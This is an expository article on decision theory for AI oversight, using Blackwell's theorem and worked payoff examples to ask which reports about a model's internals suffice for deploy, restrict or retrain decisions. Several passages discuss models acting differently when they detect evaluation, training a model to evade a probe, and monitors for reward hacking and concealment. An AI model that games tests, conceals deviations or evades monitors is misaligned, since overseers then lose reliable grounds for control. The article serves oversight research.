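# How Much of an AI Model's Internals an Overseer Must See to Make a Given Decision

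## Decisions, reports and when one report beats another

An overseer of an AI model has to decide what happens to it. A company can deploy the model, restrict it to certain users or retrain it, and a regulator can allow it onto the market or keep it off. The overseer may work on a developer's safety team, for an outside auditor or in a government agency, and she rarely sees everything about the model. She gets a report: test results, a score, a list of features, occasionally the weights themselves. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, provides a way to work out when this partial view serves her as well as the complete one. The central theorem on this question dates from the early 1950s, when statisticians wanted to know which of two experiments a person should prefer to run.

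### What there is to see

A neural network is a very long calculation. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces and that stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a particular input. A gradient measures how much an output would change if one of these numbers changed slightly. An auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that bring out a given behaviour. Weights, activations and gradients make up the model's internals.

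Nobody can read billions of numbers directly, so researchers build tools to interpret them. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and returns a score for one property, such as whether the current request concerns weapons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is less specialised. It rewrites the activations as a short list of features, many of which people can label, for example as "legal language" or "error in computer code". The rewriting is approximate and loses some of the information in the activations.

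An outsider can use only as much of this as her access allows. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows three terms for access from software testing. With black-box access, she can send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as activations or the probabilities behind the model's choice of words. White-box access covers all the internals and includes permission to fine-tune the model (train it further). The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers facts about the model's development and use, including training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators still often get only black-box access, and days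 instead of weeks to use it. Two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What a report is worth

Whether black-box access is enough depends on the decision the overseer has to make. A decision problem has four ingredients. The states are the possible answers to the overseer's question, such as "the model has a hidden flaw" and "the model is sound". The prior is the probability she gives each state before she looks. The actions are the options open to her, and the payoff u(a, θ) is how good or bad it is to take action a when the true state is θ. Setting the payoffs requires weighing harms against benefits, and the theory doesn't help with that.

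In this framework, a report is a table that gives, for each state, the probability of each message the overseer might receive. For example, if a test flags 75% of flawed models and 25% of sound ones, those two numbers fully describe the test for the purposes of the theory. The model's weights also count as a report, with an enormous number of possible messages.

Without any report, the overseer picks the action with the best expected payoff under her prior. With one, she waits for the message m, updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule and picks the action that now looks best. The value of information is the average gain from doing it the second way:

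V = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | m] ] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022), a set of lecture notes, gives a small example with two equally likely states and two actions. The action that fits the state pays 1 and the other pays 0. Guessing earns 1/2 on average. Following a test that is right 75% of the time earns 3/4, so the test is worth 1/4.

V is never negative, because the overseer can always ignore the message and do what she would have done without it. V is zero if the same action is best after every message, even if the report would change her beliefs a lot. I. J. Good published the best-known proof that V is never negative in 1967, but the idea is older. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Frank Ramsey had a version in an unpublished note and that Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

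### Garbling and Blackwell's theorem

For some pairs of reports, it is obvious which is better. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has a numerical example that fits a model test well. Flawed models come out "bad" 60% of the time, "unclear" 30% and "good" 10%; for sound models, the percentages are reversed. An assistant reports only "fail" for "bad" and "pass" for "good", and flips a coin to choose between them for "unclear". Flawed models now fail 75% of the time (60 plus half of 30) and sound ones 25%.

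The assistant's version is a garbling of the original. In general, report B is a garbling of report A if there are fixed probabilities γ(m′ | m) for turning A's messages m into B's messages m′, such that in every state θ

P_B(m′ | θ) = Σₘ γ(m′ | m) · P_A(m | θ).

θ does not appear in γ, so the assistant needs to know nothing about the model beyond the message he receives.

He also can't undo what he did. An overseer who starts at even odds puts the probability of a flaw at 6/7 if she hears "bad" but only 3/4 if she hears "fail", and no further processing of the word "fail" can raise it above 3/4.

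Blackwell's theorem, after the statistician David Blackwell, is that two conditions on a pair of reports are equivalent:

- B is a garbling of A.
- In every decision problem, whatever the prior, the actions and the payoffs, an overseer who makes the best use of A does at least as well as one who makes the best use of B.

When they hold, A stands above B (or level with it) in the Blackwell order.

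If B is a garbling of A, someone who holds A can do at least as well on average as someone who holds B. Suppose the holder of B follows some rule for acting on it. The holder of A can apply the recipe γ to her own message, randomizing where γ requires it, to produce a synthetic B message, and then follow the same rule. In each state, the synthetic message has the same probabilities as a real one, so she takes each action just as often and gets the same average payoff. She may do better by using A directly. The argument doesn't depend on the payoffs, so it holds for all of them.

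The theorem's converse says that if A never does worse than B in any decision, then a single recipe, fixed in advance, turns A into B. This is surprising because the premise concerns only payoffs, across infinitely many decision problems. Doing as well with A as with B could have required reading A's messages one way for one set of stakes and in an unrelated way for another.

Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, uses a game to prove that a single recipe exists. If A never does worse than B, then for each rule for acting on B's messages, some recipe for converting A's messages loses no more on average than B does, though the recipe may differ from rule to rule. In the game, one player picks a rule for acting on B's messages, with a loss between 0 and 1 for each combination of message and state, and tries to make the converted report lose more than the real B. Her opponent picks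 the recipe. The game has an equilibrium, and the opponent's recipe at that equilibrium loses no more than B under any rule. If that recipe produced some message more often than B does in some state, the first player could win by putting a loss on that combination and zero everywhere else. So no message is more frequent than under B in any state, and because the probabilities in each state add up to one, none is less frequent either, which means the recipe reproduces B exactly.

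Blackwell proved only part of the theorem in 1951, the year textbooks tend to give for it. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that a garbled report is never better, proved the converse for two states only, and wrote that the general case was not known. Sherman and Stein then proved the converse for reports with finitely many messages, which is why *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019) calls the result the "Blackwell-Sherman-Stein theorem". Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof and removed the restriction to finitely many messages. He also showed that when there are only two states, error rates are enough to compare two reports, so A ranks above B if, whatever rate of false alarms the overseer accepts, A lets her miss no more flawed models than B would.

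The theorem also implies that if B is not a garbling of A, some decision exists in which B does strictly better than A. If A is not a garbling of B either, the two have no ranking, and this is true of many pairs. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, a 2026 paper on AI decision aids, likewise concludes that without Blackwell dominance, no ranking of systems holds regardless of context.

Counting bits doesn't always show which of two reports is more useful. Mutual information, the usual measure in information theory, is the average reduction in uncertainty about the state. A garbling never has more of it than the original, but a report with more of it can still be less useful. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an abstract example that can be recast as a repair problem. A model is sound (probability 3/8), leaks private data (3/8),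 or has a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour (1/4). The overseer has time for one repair, worth 1 if it fits the fault and 0 otherwise. Reports X and Y both flag every model with a backdoor and a third of all the others. X spreads its false flags evenly over sound and leaky models, while Y puts all of its false flags on leaky ones. Y gives about 0.66 bits of information about the state and X about 0.31, yet the overseer earns 1/2 on average with X and only 3/8 with Y. Y is better at identifying sound models, which neither repair helps, but worse at separating the two faults she needs to tell apart.

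### Sufficient for every decision, or for one

The Blackwell order ranges over all decisions. An overseer usually has one in front of her, and there a report can lose information at no cost. Liang sets this as an exercise. Go back to the 75% test, with even odds and a payoff of 1 for the fitting action. Running the test once earns 3/4. Now run it twice, independently. With probability 5/8 the two results agree, and then they are right nine times in ten. With probability 3/8 they disagree, and the overseer is back to guessing. Her expected payoff is

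5/8 × 9/10 + 3/8 × 1/2 = 3/4,

exactly what it was before. The single run is a garbling of the pair (forget the second result) and contains strictly less about the model, but for this decision the loss doesn't matter.

With the same model and test but different stakes, the second run does matter. Suppose deploying a sound model gains 1, deploying a flawed one loses 4, and withholding the model gains 0. Deploying is then better than withholding only if the overseer is more than 80% sure the model is sound. One clean result makes her only 75% sure, so she withholds the model whatever a single run shows, and that run is worth nothing. Two clean results make her 90% sure, so deploying has an expected value of 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5. Two clean results occur 5/16 of the time, so the pair of runs is worth about 0.16.

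Calling a report "good enough" can mean two things. A report is sufficient for a decision if the overseer does as well on that decision as she would with the full internals. It is sufficient for every decision about a given state if this holds whatever her payoffs and prior. People easily assume the second claim when they have only shown the first, which is weaker, for instance when they make a test that worked well for one release the standard test for all releases.

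A report can have the stronger property without including all the weights. Blackwell showed in 1951 that one can replace the outcome of any experiment with a list of probabilities, one for each state, and lose nothing. If the only states are "flawed" and "sound", then the probability of a flaw given everything in the internals is as good as the internals themselves for every decision that depends only on whether the model is flawed. Somebody still has to calculate that probability, and a probe's score is at best a rough approximation of it. The probability is also not enough for an overseer who later needs to know which kind of flaw the model has.

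A report can contain even less information if it only has to support one decision. Someone who has access to the full internals and knows the overseer's prior and payoffs need only tell her which action is best. If there are three possible actions, the report needs only three possible messages, however large the model is. The same recommendation may be useless to another overseer who weighs the harms differently.

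A middle option is to compare reports over a limited family of decisions. Blackwell did this in 1953 for problems with a fixed number of actions, and *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (2019) does it for a chosen set of payoffs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) examines a related legal question, whether records of an AI agent's actions are enough to make one specific determination. It proposes a test in which expert panels try to make that determination from bare logs or from richer records.

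### Why the full internals are never worse, and for whom

Any summary computed from a model's internals, such as a probe's score or a list of SAE features, depends only on those internals and perhaps some random numbers. Given the same internals, the computation works the same way whether or not the model has the flaw, which is the condition on γ. Every such summary is therefore a garbling of the internals, and by the simulation argument the full internals are at least as good for every decision. The same is true of ordinary behavioural tests, since anyone who holds the weights can run the model on the same inputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) similarly describes stronger access as bringing an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch.

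The result covers only what one can compute from the model's internals. It does not cover a developer's note that the training data contained the answers to a benchmark, or a test of the finished product with its input and output filters switched on. White-box access and good documentation can each provide something the other lacks, and then neither ranks above the other. An overseer who has both ranks above an overseer who has only one. This is a good reason to distinguish access to the model from information about it, as Charnock and colleagues do.

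The result also makes assumptions about the overseer, most importantly that she can reason without limit. The formula for V assumes that she works out the exact probability of every state from billions of weights and then chooses the best action. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that she must also be certain in advance that she will do both. His counterexamples are a prisoner whose captor is about to tamper with his brain, so that he will draw the opposite conclusion from whatever he sees, and a compulsive loser who updates correctly and then picks the worst act. Real overseers fail in a more ordinary way, because they cannot use everything they see. The formula also requires a definite prior. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, who have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Most people who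 have to judge whether a new model has a hidden flaw have imprecise beliefs of this kind.

Access to the internals must also involve no expense, delay or risk of leaks. If these drawbacks amount to c, the internals are worth V − c, and a summary with smaller drawbacks can be worth more.

Finally, inspecting something must not change it. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. Models and developers can both break this assumption. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and evaluators already have to allow for that. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 320 automated audits per model, which looked for behaviour such as resisting shutdown or switching off logs. Evaluators dropped the audits in which a judge rated the model as aware of the evaluation. Beam had no violations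 in the shutdown and oversight scenarios, but that result covers only the remaining audits. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

Blackwell's theorem compares two fixed tables of probabilities, but adaptation changes the table. If a developer learns that the overseer will read a certain probe and trains the model until the probe stops flagging it, the probe's old error rates no longer apply. An overseer who still trusts them can end up worse off than if she had never asked for the score.

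## Deploy, restrict or retrain: a worked example with three kinds of model

An overseer must decide whether to deploy a finished model to everyone, restrict it to vetted users or send it back for retraining. The model may be sound, or it may have a narrow flaw, such as writing insecure code whenever a request mentions one particular library. It may also have a broad flaw, such as misleading users across many kinds of task. The example and its numbers are invented.

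| | Sound (probability 0.7) | Narrow flaw (0.2) | Broad flaw (0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy | 10 | −20 | −100 |
| Restrict | 6 | 5 | −40 |
| Retrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Retraining has a payoff of zero, and the other payoffs measure how much better or worse the overseer does than if she retrained. Restricting a sound model to vetted users wastes some of its value. Those users can work around a narrow flaw, but a broad one harms them too.

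With no report, deploying has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = −7. Restricting has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 − 0.1 × 40 = 1.2, which is more than the 0 from retraining, so she restricts. Suppose the full internals would show her which kind of model it is. She would deploy a sound model, restrict one with a narrow flaw and retrain one with a broad flaw, for an expected payoff of 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 8. Seeing the full internals raises her expected payoff by 6.8, and no other report about these three states can raise it more.

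### One yes-or-no answer

Suppose she gets the answer to only one question, "any flaw?" If the answer is "no", the model is sound and she deploys it. If the answer is "yes", the flaw is narrow with probability 2/3 and broad with probability 1/3. Restricting the model would then have an average payoff of 2/3 × 5 − 1/3 × 40 = −10, so she retrains it. Her average payoff across both answers is 0.7 × 10 = 7.

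If the overseer asks whether the model has a broad flaw, she retrains it after a "yes". After a "no", the model could still have a narrow flaw. Deploying it adds 0.7 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 3 to her average payoff, while restricting it adds 0.7 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.2. She therefore restricts it and averages 5.2.

The only other way to divide the three states in two is to ask "narrow flaw?", and the answer has no value to the overseer because it never changes her decision. She would restrict the model without asking, and she also restricts it after a "yes". After a "no", restricting is still slightly better than retraining. Yet the answer removes about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the model, compared with 0.47 for "broad flaw?".

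The ranking of the questions changes when the overseer has fewer options. For example, a developer that has no way to vet users can't restrict a model, and a licence may rule out deploying to the general public.

| Options open to her | No report | "Any flaw?" | "Broad flaw?" | Full internals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 1.2 | 7 | 5.2 | 8 |
| Deploy or retrain | 0 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
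| Restrict or retrain | 1.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Deploy or restrict | 1.2 | 4 | 1.2 | 4 |

If the overseer can only deploy or retrain, "any flaw?" is sufficient, because she would retrain a model with either flaw. If she can only restrict or retrain, "broad flaw?" is sufficient, because she would restrict both a sound model and a narrowly flawed one. If she can only deploy or restrict, "broad flaw?" is useless, because she would restrict the model whatever the answer.

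Each question beats the other in some row of the table, so by Blackwell's theorem neither is a garbling of the other. This also follows from what each answer leaves out. A "yes" to "any flaw?" doesn't distinguish narrow flaws from broad ones, and a "no" to "broad flaw?" doesn't distinguish sound models from narrowly flawed ones. No later processing can recover either distinction. In Liang's terms for reports without noise, each question partitions the states, and neither partition refines the other.

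The ranking can also flip when only the probabilities change. If they were 0.4 for sound, 0.5 for a narrow flaw and 0.1 for a broad one, her average payoff would be 4 with the answer to "any flaw?" and 4.9 with the answer to "broad flaw?". So an evaluator who has to pick one question in advance needs to know both what the overseer can do and roughly how common each kind of flaw is.

### A noisy answer

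Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the answer to "any flaw?" is right with probability q whatever the state, so a test with q = 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

After a "yes", restricting adds 0.7(1 − q) × 6 + 0.2q × 5 − 0.1q × 40 = 4.2 − 7.2q to her average payoff, and retraining adds 0. Restricting is better until q reaches about 0.58. After a "no", deploying adds 21q − 14 and restricting adds 7.2q − 3, so deploying is better only once q passes about 0.80. Her average payoff with the test, for q from 0.5 up, is therefore:

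- 1.2 up to q ≈ 0.58, where she restricts whatever the answer;
- 7.2q − 3 from there to q ≈ 0.80, where a "yes" makes her retrain and a "no" still isn't enough for her to deploy;
- 21q − 14 above that, where she deploys after a "no".

So a test that is right 58% of the time is worth nothing to her, even though it shifts her beliefs. The test errs equally often on both kinds of flaw, so its result changes the probability that the model is sound but not the two-to-one ratio between the flaws. Restricting is best while that probability lies between 0.625 and about 0.90. She starts at 0.7, close to the lower end, so a test needs much less accuracy to make her give up restricting after a bad result than to make her deploy after a good one. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove the general version: information is worth nothing exactly when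 one action that was best beforehand stays best after every message that can occur.

As accuracy rises, an extra percentage point is worth nothing at first, then 0.07, then 0.21. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* describes the same pattern of straight segments, with a kink wherever the best action changes, for any report whose message probabilities change linearly with effort. If each percentage point reduced the overseer's payoff by the same amount, she would choose all fifty points above a coin flip when that amount was below 0.116 and none when it was higher.

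How often a test leads the overseer to the best action for the model's true state is also a poor guide to which test she should choose. A noisy "any flaw?" test must be right more than 91% of the time to beat a perfect "broad flaw?" test. At 90%, it gives her an average payoff of 4.9, against 5.2 for the perfect test, even though it leads her to the best action 72% of the time and the perfect test does so only 30% of the time. With the perfect test she restricts every sound model, but each of those mistakes loses little. With the noisy test she deploys a tenth of the broadly flawed models, and each one loses as much as ten sound ones earn. In *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026) prove for choices between two options that, in general, how confident a person can be of having chosen correctly does not determine how well she does on average. The two measures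 agree in tasks that pay only for being correct.

### Why slight information is often worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that this slow start also occurs beyond examples with three actions. Their theorem concerns a family of reports that starts at pure noise and improves gradually. Under its conditions, the first small improvement has zero marginal value. So if any better report in the family has value, there must be a range over which each step of improvement is worth more than the last.

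Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, set out the conditions:

- There are finitely many states and finitely many messages.
- The probability of each message in each state changes smoothly as the report improves from nothing.
- The overseer has a best way of acting that changes continuously as the report improves from nothing, and that ignores the message when the report is pure noise.

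The theorem holds because a slightly better report changes only two things, how often each message appears in each state and what she does after each message. When the report is close to pure noise, she does almost the same thing after every message, so it hardly matters which one appears. The small changes in her action hardly matter either, because she was already taking her best action, and a small move away from a best action gains or loses almost nothing.

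In the three-action example, slight information doesn't change the overseer's choice, so it is worth exactly zero. An overseer with a finer control, such as the number of users to admit, would adjust it a little after every message. De Lara and Gossner show that the value of information to such an overseer grows roughly with the square of how far it moves her beliefs, so a report that moves them half as far is worth about a quarter as much.

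The exceptions matter more in practice than the theorem. If the overseer is indifferent between two actions beforehand, any evidence can break the tie. With probabilities of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, restricting and retraining both have an expected payoff of 0. A noisy answer to "any flaw?" that is correct with probability q is then worth 7.5 × (q − 0.5), so any improvement on a coin flip has value. Above about q = 0.85 it is worth more than that, because a "no" is enough for her to deploy. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* identifies which reports can have value as soon as they are slightly informative. If beliefs change slowly enough on average as the report first becomes informative, its marginal value starts at zero whatever the payoffs. If they change faster, even slight information is valuable for some payoffs.

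The other exception is a message that is rare but decisive. Suppose that a red team, a group of testers who attack the model, detects a broad flaw with probability r and never raises a false alarm. Finding a flaw makes the overseer retrain a model she would otherwise have restricted, which saves her 40, so the red team is worth 0.1 × r × 40 = 4r. Even a team that misses 95% of broad flaws is worth 0.2. Such a team provides 0.017 bits of mutual information, almost the same as the 0.016 bits from the 58% test, which is worth nothing. Chade and Schlee give an abstract example in which one message can occur in only one state, so it identifies that state however rarely it occurs.

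Whether a small amount of information is useful depends on the form it comes in. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) measures the amount of information in a report by how far it moves beliefs on average. If the decision-maker gets the most useful report of each size, the marginal value of information is positive from the start and never increases. If she gets the least useful one, the marginal value almost always starts at zero. For an overseer with a small testing budget whose decision is not close, this favours a small chance of conclusive evidence over a guaranteed weak hint.

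Weak tests can still be useful in combination. Two independent runs of the 58% test are together worth about 0.27, because two "yes" answers are enough to make the overseer retrain. This value assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful if the same blind spot causes both.

### No more messages than actions

An overseer who learns only whether the model has any flaw gets 7, one less than she could get with the full internals. A general rule explains the gap. The coarsest sufficient report never needs more messages than there are actions, because one message per action is enough to identify the best one.

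To see why, start from the full internals and write down, for each thing she might observe there, the action she would take. Then replace each observation with the name of its action. Suppose that restricting is the best response to observation m and also to observation m′. Someone who knows only that one of the two occurred has, for every action a, the expected payoff

E[u(a, θ) | m or m′] = λ · E[u(a, θ) | m] + (1 − λ) · E[u(a, θ) | m′],

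where λ is the probability that it was m. Restricting gives the highest value of both terms on the right, so it gives the highest value on the left. She loses nothing by knowing only the name of the action, and the same merging works for any number of observations.

*Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2020) uses this merging step to show that each message can stand for a different action. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) prove a related result for a writer whose goals differ from the reader's. Whatever the writer can achieve with any report, he can also achieve with one that recommends an action the reader is willing to take.

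Each of the three actions in the example is best for some kind of model, so a sufficient report needs three messages, which is more than one bit can carry. With only two messages, the overseer can use at most two actions, so she can't do better than if she saw the full internals but was limited to her best pair of actions. The last column of the table of options gives 7, 5.2 and 4 for the three pairs. "Any flaw?" earns 7, so no other one-bit report can beat it.

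Three messages would be enough to choose among three actions even if the internals distinguished ten thousand kinds of flaw. An old principle in economics is that states need to be described only as finely as the payoffs require. *The Payoff-Relevant Description of States and Acts* (Marschak, 1963) is an early statement of this principle.

When the internals leave some doubt about the model's state, counting states instead of actions can give the wrong number of messages. Suppose a model can only be sound or broadly flawed, with no narrow flaw possible. An overseer who knew which it was would deploy a sound model and retrain a broadly flawed one, and would never restrict. But if the evidence puts the probability that the model is sound between about 0.87 and 0.94, restricting is best. She may therefore need three messages, one for each action, even though there are only two states.

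The proof relies on expected payoffs being averages. Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano (2025), in *The Recommendation Principle in Information Design*, find the exact condition under which naming an action is enough for a reader whose choice depends only on her beliefs after the message. It is enough if and only if any action that is best at two different beliefs is also best at every mixture of them. This could fail for an official who will testify about a model only if she is nearly certain that it is sound or nearly certain that it is dangerous. If she is told only "testify", she can't tell which is true, so she is no longer nearly certain and would prefer to stay silent. *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* (2026) notes that naming an action also may not be enough for readers who are not risk-neutral, and that recommending a belief instead can fix this. Ordinary caution about bad outcomes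 is not a problem, because the payoffs can already include it, as the −100 does here.

### One report for several overseers

The writer of a report that only names the best action must know the overseer's payoffs and, if the internals leave doubt about the state, her prior. For instance, if the answer to "any flaw?" is "yes", retraining is best only if broad flaws make up more than a ninth of all flaws. An overseer who thinks they are rarer should restrict the model, but if the report contains only the word "retrain", she can't tell that its writer disagrees with her about how common broad flaws are.

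She also has to trust the writer, which takes more than honesty about results. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a prosecutor who must disclose everything he finds but may choose what to investigate. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, yet the prosecutor gets her to convict 60% of all defendants. A developer who chooses which tests to run has the same kind of influence.

The natural reply is to report facts instead of a recommendation, in enough detail for anyone who might plausibly rely on them. Two states can share a message only if every plausible overseer has some action that is best in both. Suppose a company's safety team can deploy or retrain, a regulator can only restrict or retrain, and both have the payoffs in the example. A report written for the safety team records only whether the model has any flaw, and if the regulator has to use it, she averages 4.2 instead of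 5.2. A report written for the regulator records only whether the model has a broad flaw, and it leaves the safety team with 3 instead of 7. A report with the three messages "sound", "narrow flaw" and "broad flaw" is sufficient for both. It would also suit a third overseer with the same payoffs, except that restricting a model with a narrow flaw is worth −5 to her because her vetted users are hospitals, so she would retrain after reading "narrow flaw".

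A report has to be longer when its writer doesn't know which payoffs the reader has. *Irrationality as a mean of regularization in Bayesian Persuasion* (Murra-Anton et al., 2025) replaces the single recommended action with a plan that names one action for each possible type of reader. It derives an upper limit on the number of messages by multiplying together the numbers of actions open to each reader of each type. For the safety team and the regulator, the limit is 2 × 2 = 4, but they need only three messages because in no state is it best for the safety team to deploy while the regulator retrains. For ten overseers with three actions each, the limit is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The number needed will usually be far smaller because the overseers' best actions tend to change together, and if the internals determine the state, it never exceeds the number of states.

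Finer distinctions are also usually harder to measure accurately. Suppose testers can correctly tell whether a model has any flaw 98% of the time, but can correctly sort models into the three kinds only 90% of the time, with errors split evenly between the two wrong kinds. An overseer with all three options averages 6.58 with the coarse answer and 6.51 with the fine one. With the fine answer instead of the coarse one, the safety team's average would fall from 6.58 to 5.60, and the regulator's would rise from 4.06 to 4.54. Sending each a separate short report wouldn't remove the conflict if the testers have to choose which question to spend their time on. Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank the two noisy reports, because neither is a garbling of the other, so somebody has to decide whether the safety team's loss matters more than the regulator's gain.

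## Two monitoring systems that cannot be ranked

In the last example, neither one-bit report was a garbling of the other, because each question missed a distinction that the other drew. The reason can be much harder to spot when reports are noisy. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) constructs two monitors, P and Q. P scores well above Q on the usual measures of information, but an overseer with a simple decision to make should choose Q.

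The monitors watch an AI agent at work. The agent is in one of three equally likely states. It may be working honestly, or it may be deviating in one of two ways, for which Liu's examples are reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) and concealment. Each monitor returns one of two signals, labelled "low" and "high" here, with these probabilities:

| | P: low | P: high | Q: low | Q: high |
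| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Reward hacking | 1/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Concealment | 4/5 | 1/5 | 11/15 | 4/15 |

With both monitors, reward hacking makes "high" more common and concealment makes "low" more common. Both effects are stronger with P.

The overseer can let the agent continue or audit it. Continuing has a payoff of 2 if the agent is honest and 0 otherwise. Auditing has a payoff of 1 if the agent is deviating in either way and 0 if it is honest. Continuing is therefore better when the probability of honesty is above 1/3. Her prior probability is 1/3, so without a report either action has an expected payoff of 2/3.

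P doesn't help her. A "low" from P raises the probability of concealment and lowers the probability of reward hacking by the same amount, so the probability of honesty stays at 1/3. A "high" also leaves it at 1/3, so her expected payoff is still 2/3.

Q is less symmetric. The two deviations together produce "low" more often than honest work does, so the probability of honesty falls to 0.31 after a "low" and rises to 0.37 after a "high". She audits after a "low" and continues after a "high", which gives

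1/3 × (2/5 + 11/15) + 1/3 × (2 × 1/2) = 32/45 ≈ 0.71.

Knowing the state would give her 4/3, so Q isn't a good monitor for this decision either, but unlike P, it is better than nothing. The result doesn't depend on the tie at 1/3. When Liu raises the payoff for letting an honest agent continue from 2 to 2 + ε, Q keeps a lead of 2/45 − ε/6 as long as ε is below 4/15.

### What the information measures miss

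The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how strongly a signal tends to point to the true state over one particular alternative. If signal s has probability p(s) in the true state and q(s) in the alternative, the divergence is

D(p ‖ q) = Σₛ p(s) · log₂[ p(s) / q(s) ],

which is the average evidence, in bits, from one reading. Three states make six ordered pairs, and P has the higher divergence for all of them:

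| True state and alternative | P | Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, not reward hacking | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Honest, not concealment | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Reward hacking, not honest | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Concealment, not honest | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Reward hacking, not concealment | 1.20 | 0.35 |
| Concealment, not reward hacking | 1.20 | 0.33 |

P also has about three times as much mutual information with the state as Q does (0.19 bits against 0.06). Most of P's advantage comes from telling the two deviations apart, which doesn't help the overseer here because she would audit in both cases. If she already knew that the agent was deviating, with both deviations equally likely, and had to pick the remedy, she would be right 80% of the time with P and 67% with Q. So each monitor is better for some decision, and neither is a garbling of the other.

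The KL divergence compares two states at a time, and for any two states P is better. If concealment is impossible, someone who has P can reproduce Q exactly by flipping a third of P's signals at random. Honest work then still gives "low" half the time, and reward hacking gives it 2/5 of the time. If reward hacking is impossible instead, flipping a ninth of the signals reproduces Q. Another rule works if the agent is certainly deviating. But a garbling has to follow the same rule in every state, and the person flipping the signals doesn't know which deviation is possible, so he can't know whether to flip a third of them or a ninth.

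### Why more readings don't produce a ranking

Two reports that cannot be ranked on one reading can sometimes be ranked when the overseer takes many independent readings of each. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two states. One report is binary, and the other returns a number between 0 and 1. On a single reading, the binary report is slightly better for guessing the state (56.5% correct against 56.25%). But at every sample size above some threshold, the other report is at least as good for every decision. Mu and colleagues call this dominance in large samples.

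Liu proves that P never dominates Q in this way, because however many readings are taken, those from P cannot reproduce an equal number from Q. The proof uses likelihood ratios, which divide a signal's probability under each deviation by its probability under honest work. The ratios for (reward hacking, concealment) are (0.4, 1.6) for P's "low", (1.6, 0.4) for P's "high" and (1.2, 0.533…) for Q's "high". Each pair multiplies to 0.64.

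When a garbling combines several signals into one message, the message's ratios are a weighted average of the signals' ratios. Averaging two different pairs that each multiply to 0.64 gives a pair with a larger product. For instance, an even mix of P's two signals has ratios (1, 1), whose product is 1. Q's "high" has ratios (1.2, 0.533…), which multiply to 0.64, so a garbling of P could produce it only from a signal that already has those ratios, and P has no such signal.

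The same argument works for n readings. The ratios multiply to 0.64ⁿ for every sequence of n signals from P and for a run of n "high" signals from Q. P would need a sequence whose ratios exactly match those of that run. If the sequence contains m "high" signals, a match requires 4²ᵐ = 9ⁿ, which is impossible because the left side is even or 1 and the right side is an odd number above 1. Liu also checked the counterexample in the proof assistant Lean.

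With two readings, P becomes better for the audit decision, with a payoff of 0.79 against 0.73 for Q, because one "low" and one "high" are typical of honest work and much less typical of either deviation. With many readings, the overseer can identify the state almost perfectly with either monitor, and both payoffs approach 4/3. Q is still better for some decision at every sample size, though the decision may change with the sample size. For two readings, suppose that auditing has a payoff of 0 and continuing has a payoff of 6 if the agent is honest, −2 if it is reward hacking and −10 if it is concealing something. With P the overseer should audit whatever she sees, for a payoff of 0, but with Q she should continue after two "high" signals, which raises her average payoff to 0.02.

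### The conjecture about large samples

Mu and colleagues worked out when one report dominates another in large samples if there are only two states. KL divergences aren't enough to decide it. One of their examples has a report that is ahead on both KL divergences, but its strongest signal only doubles the odds of one of the states, while the other report has a signal that triples them. A run of n such signals multiplies the odds by 3ⁿ, which n readings of the first report can't match. Their theorem therefore uses the whole family of Rényi divergences,

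R_t(p ‖ q) = 1/(t − 1) · log₂ Σₛ p(s)ᵗ q(s)¹⁻ᵗ.

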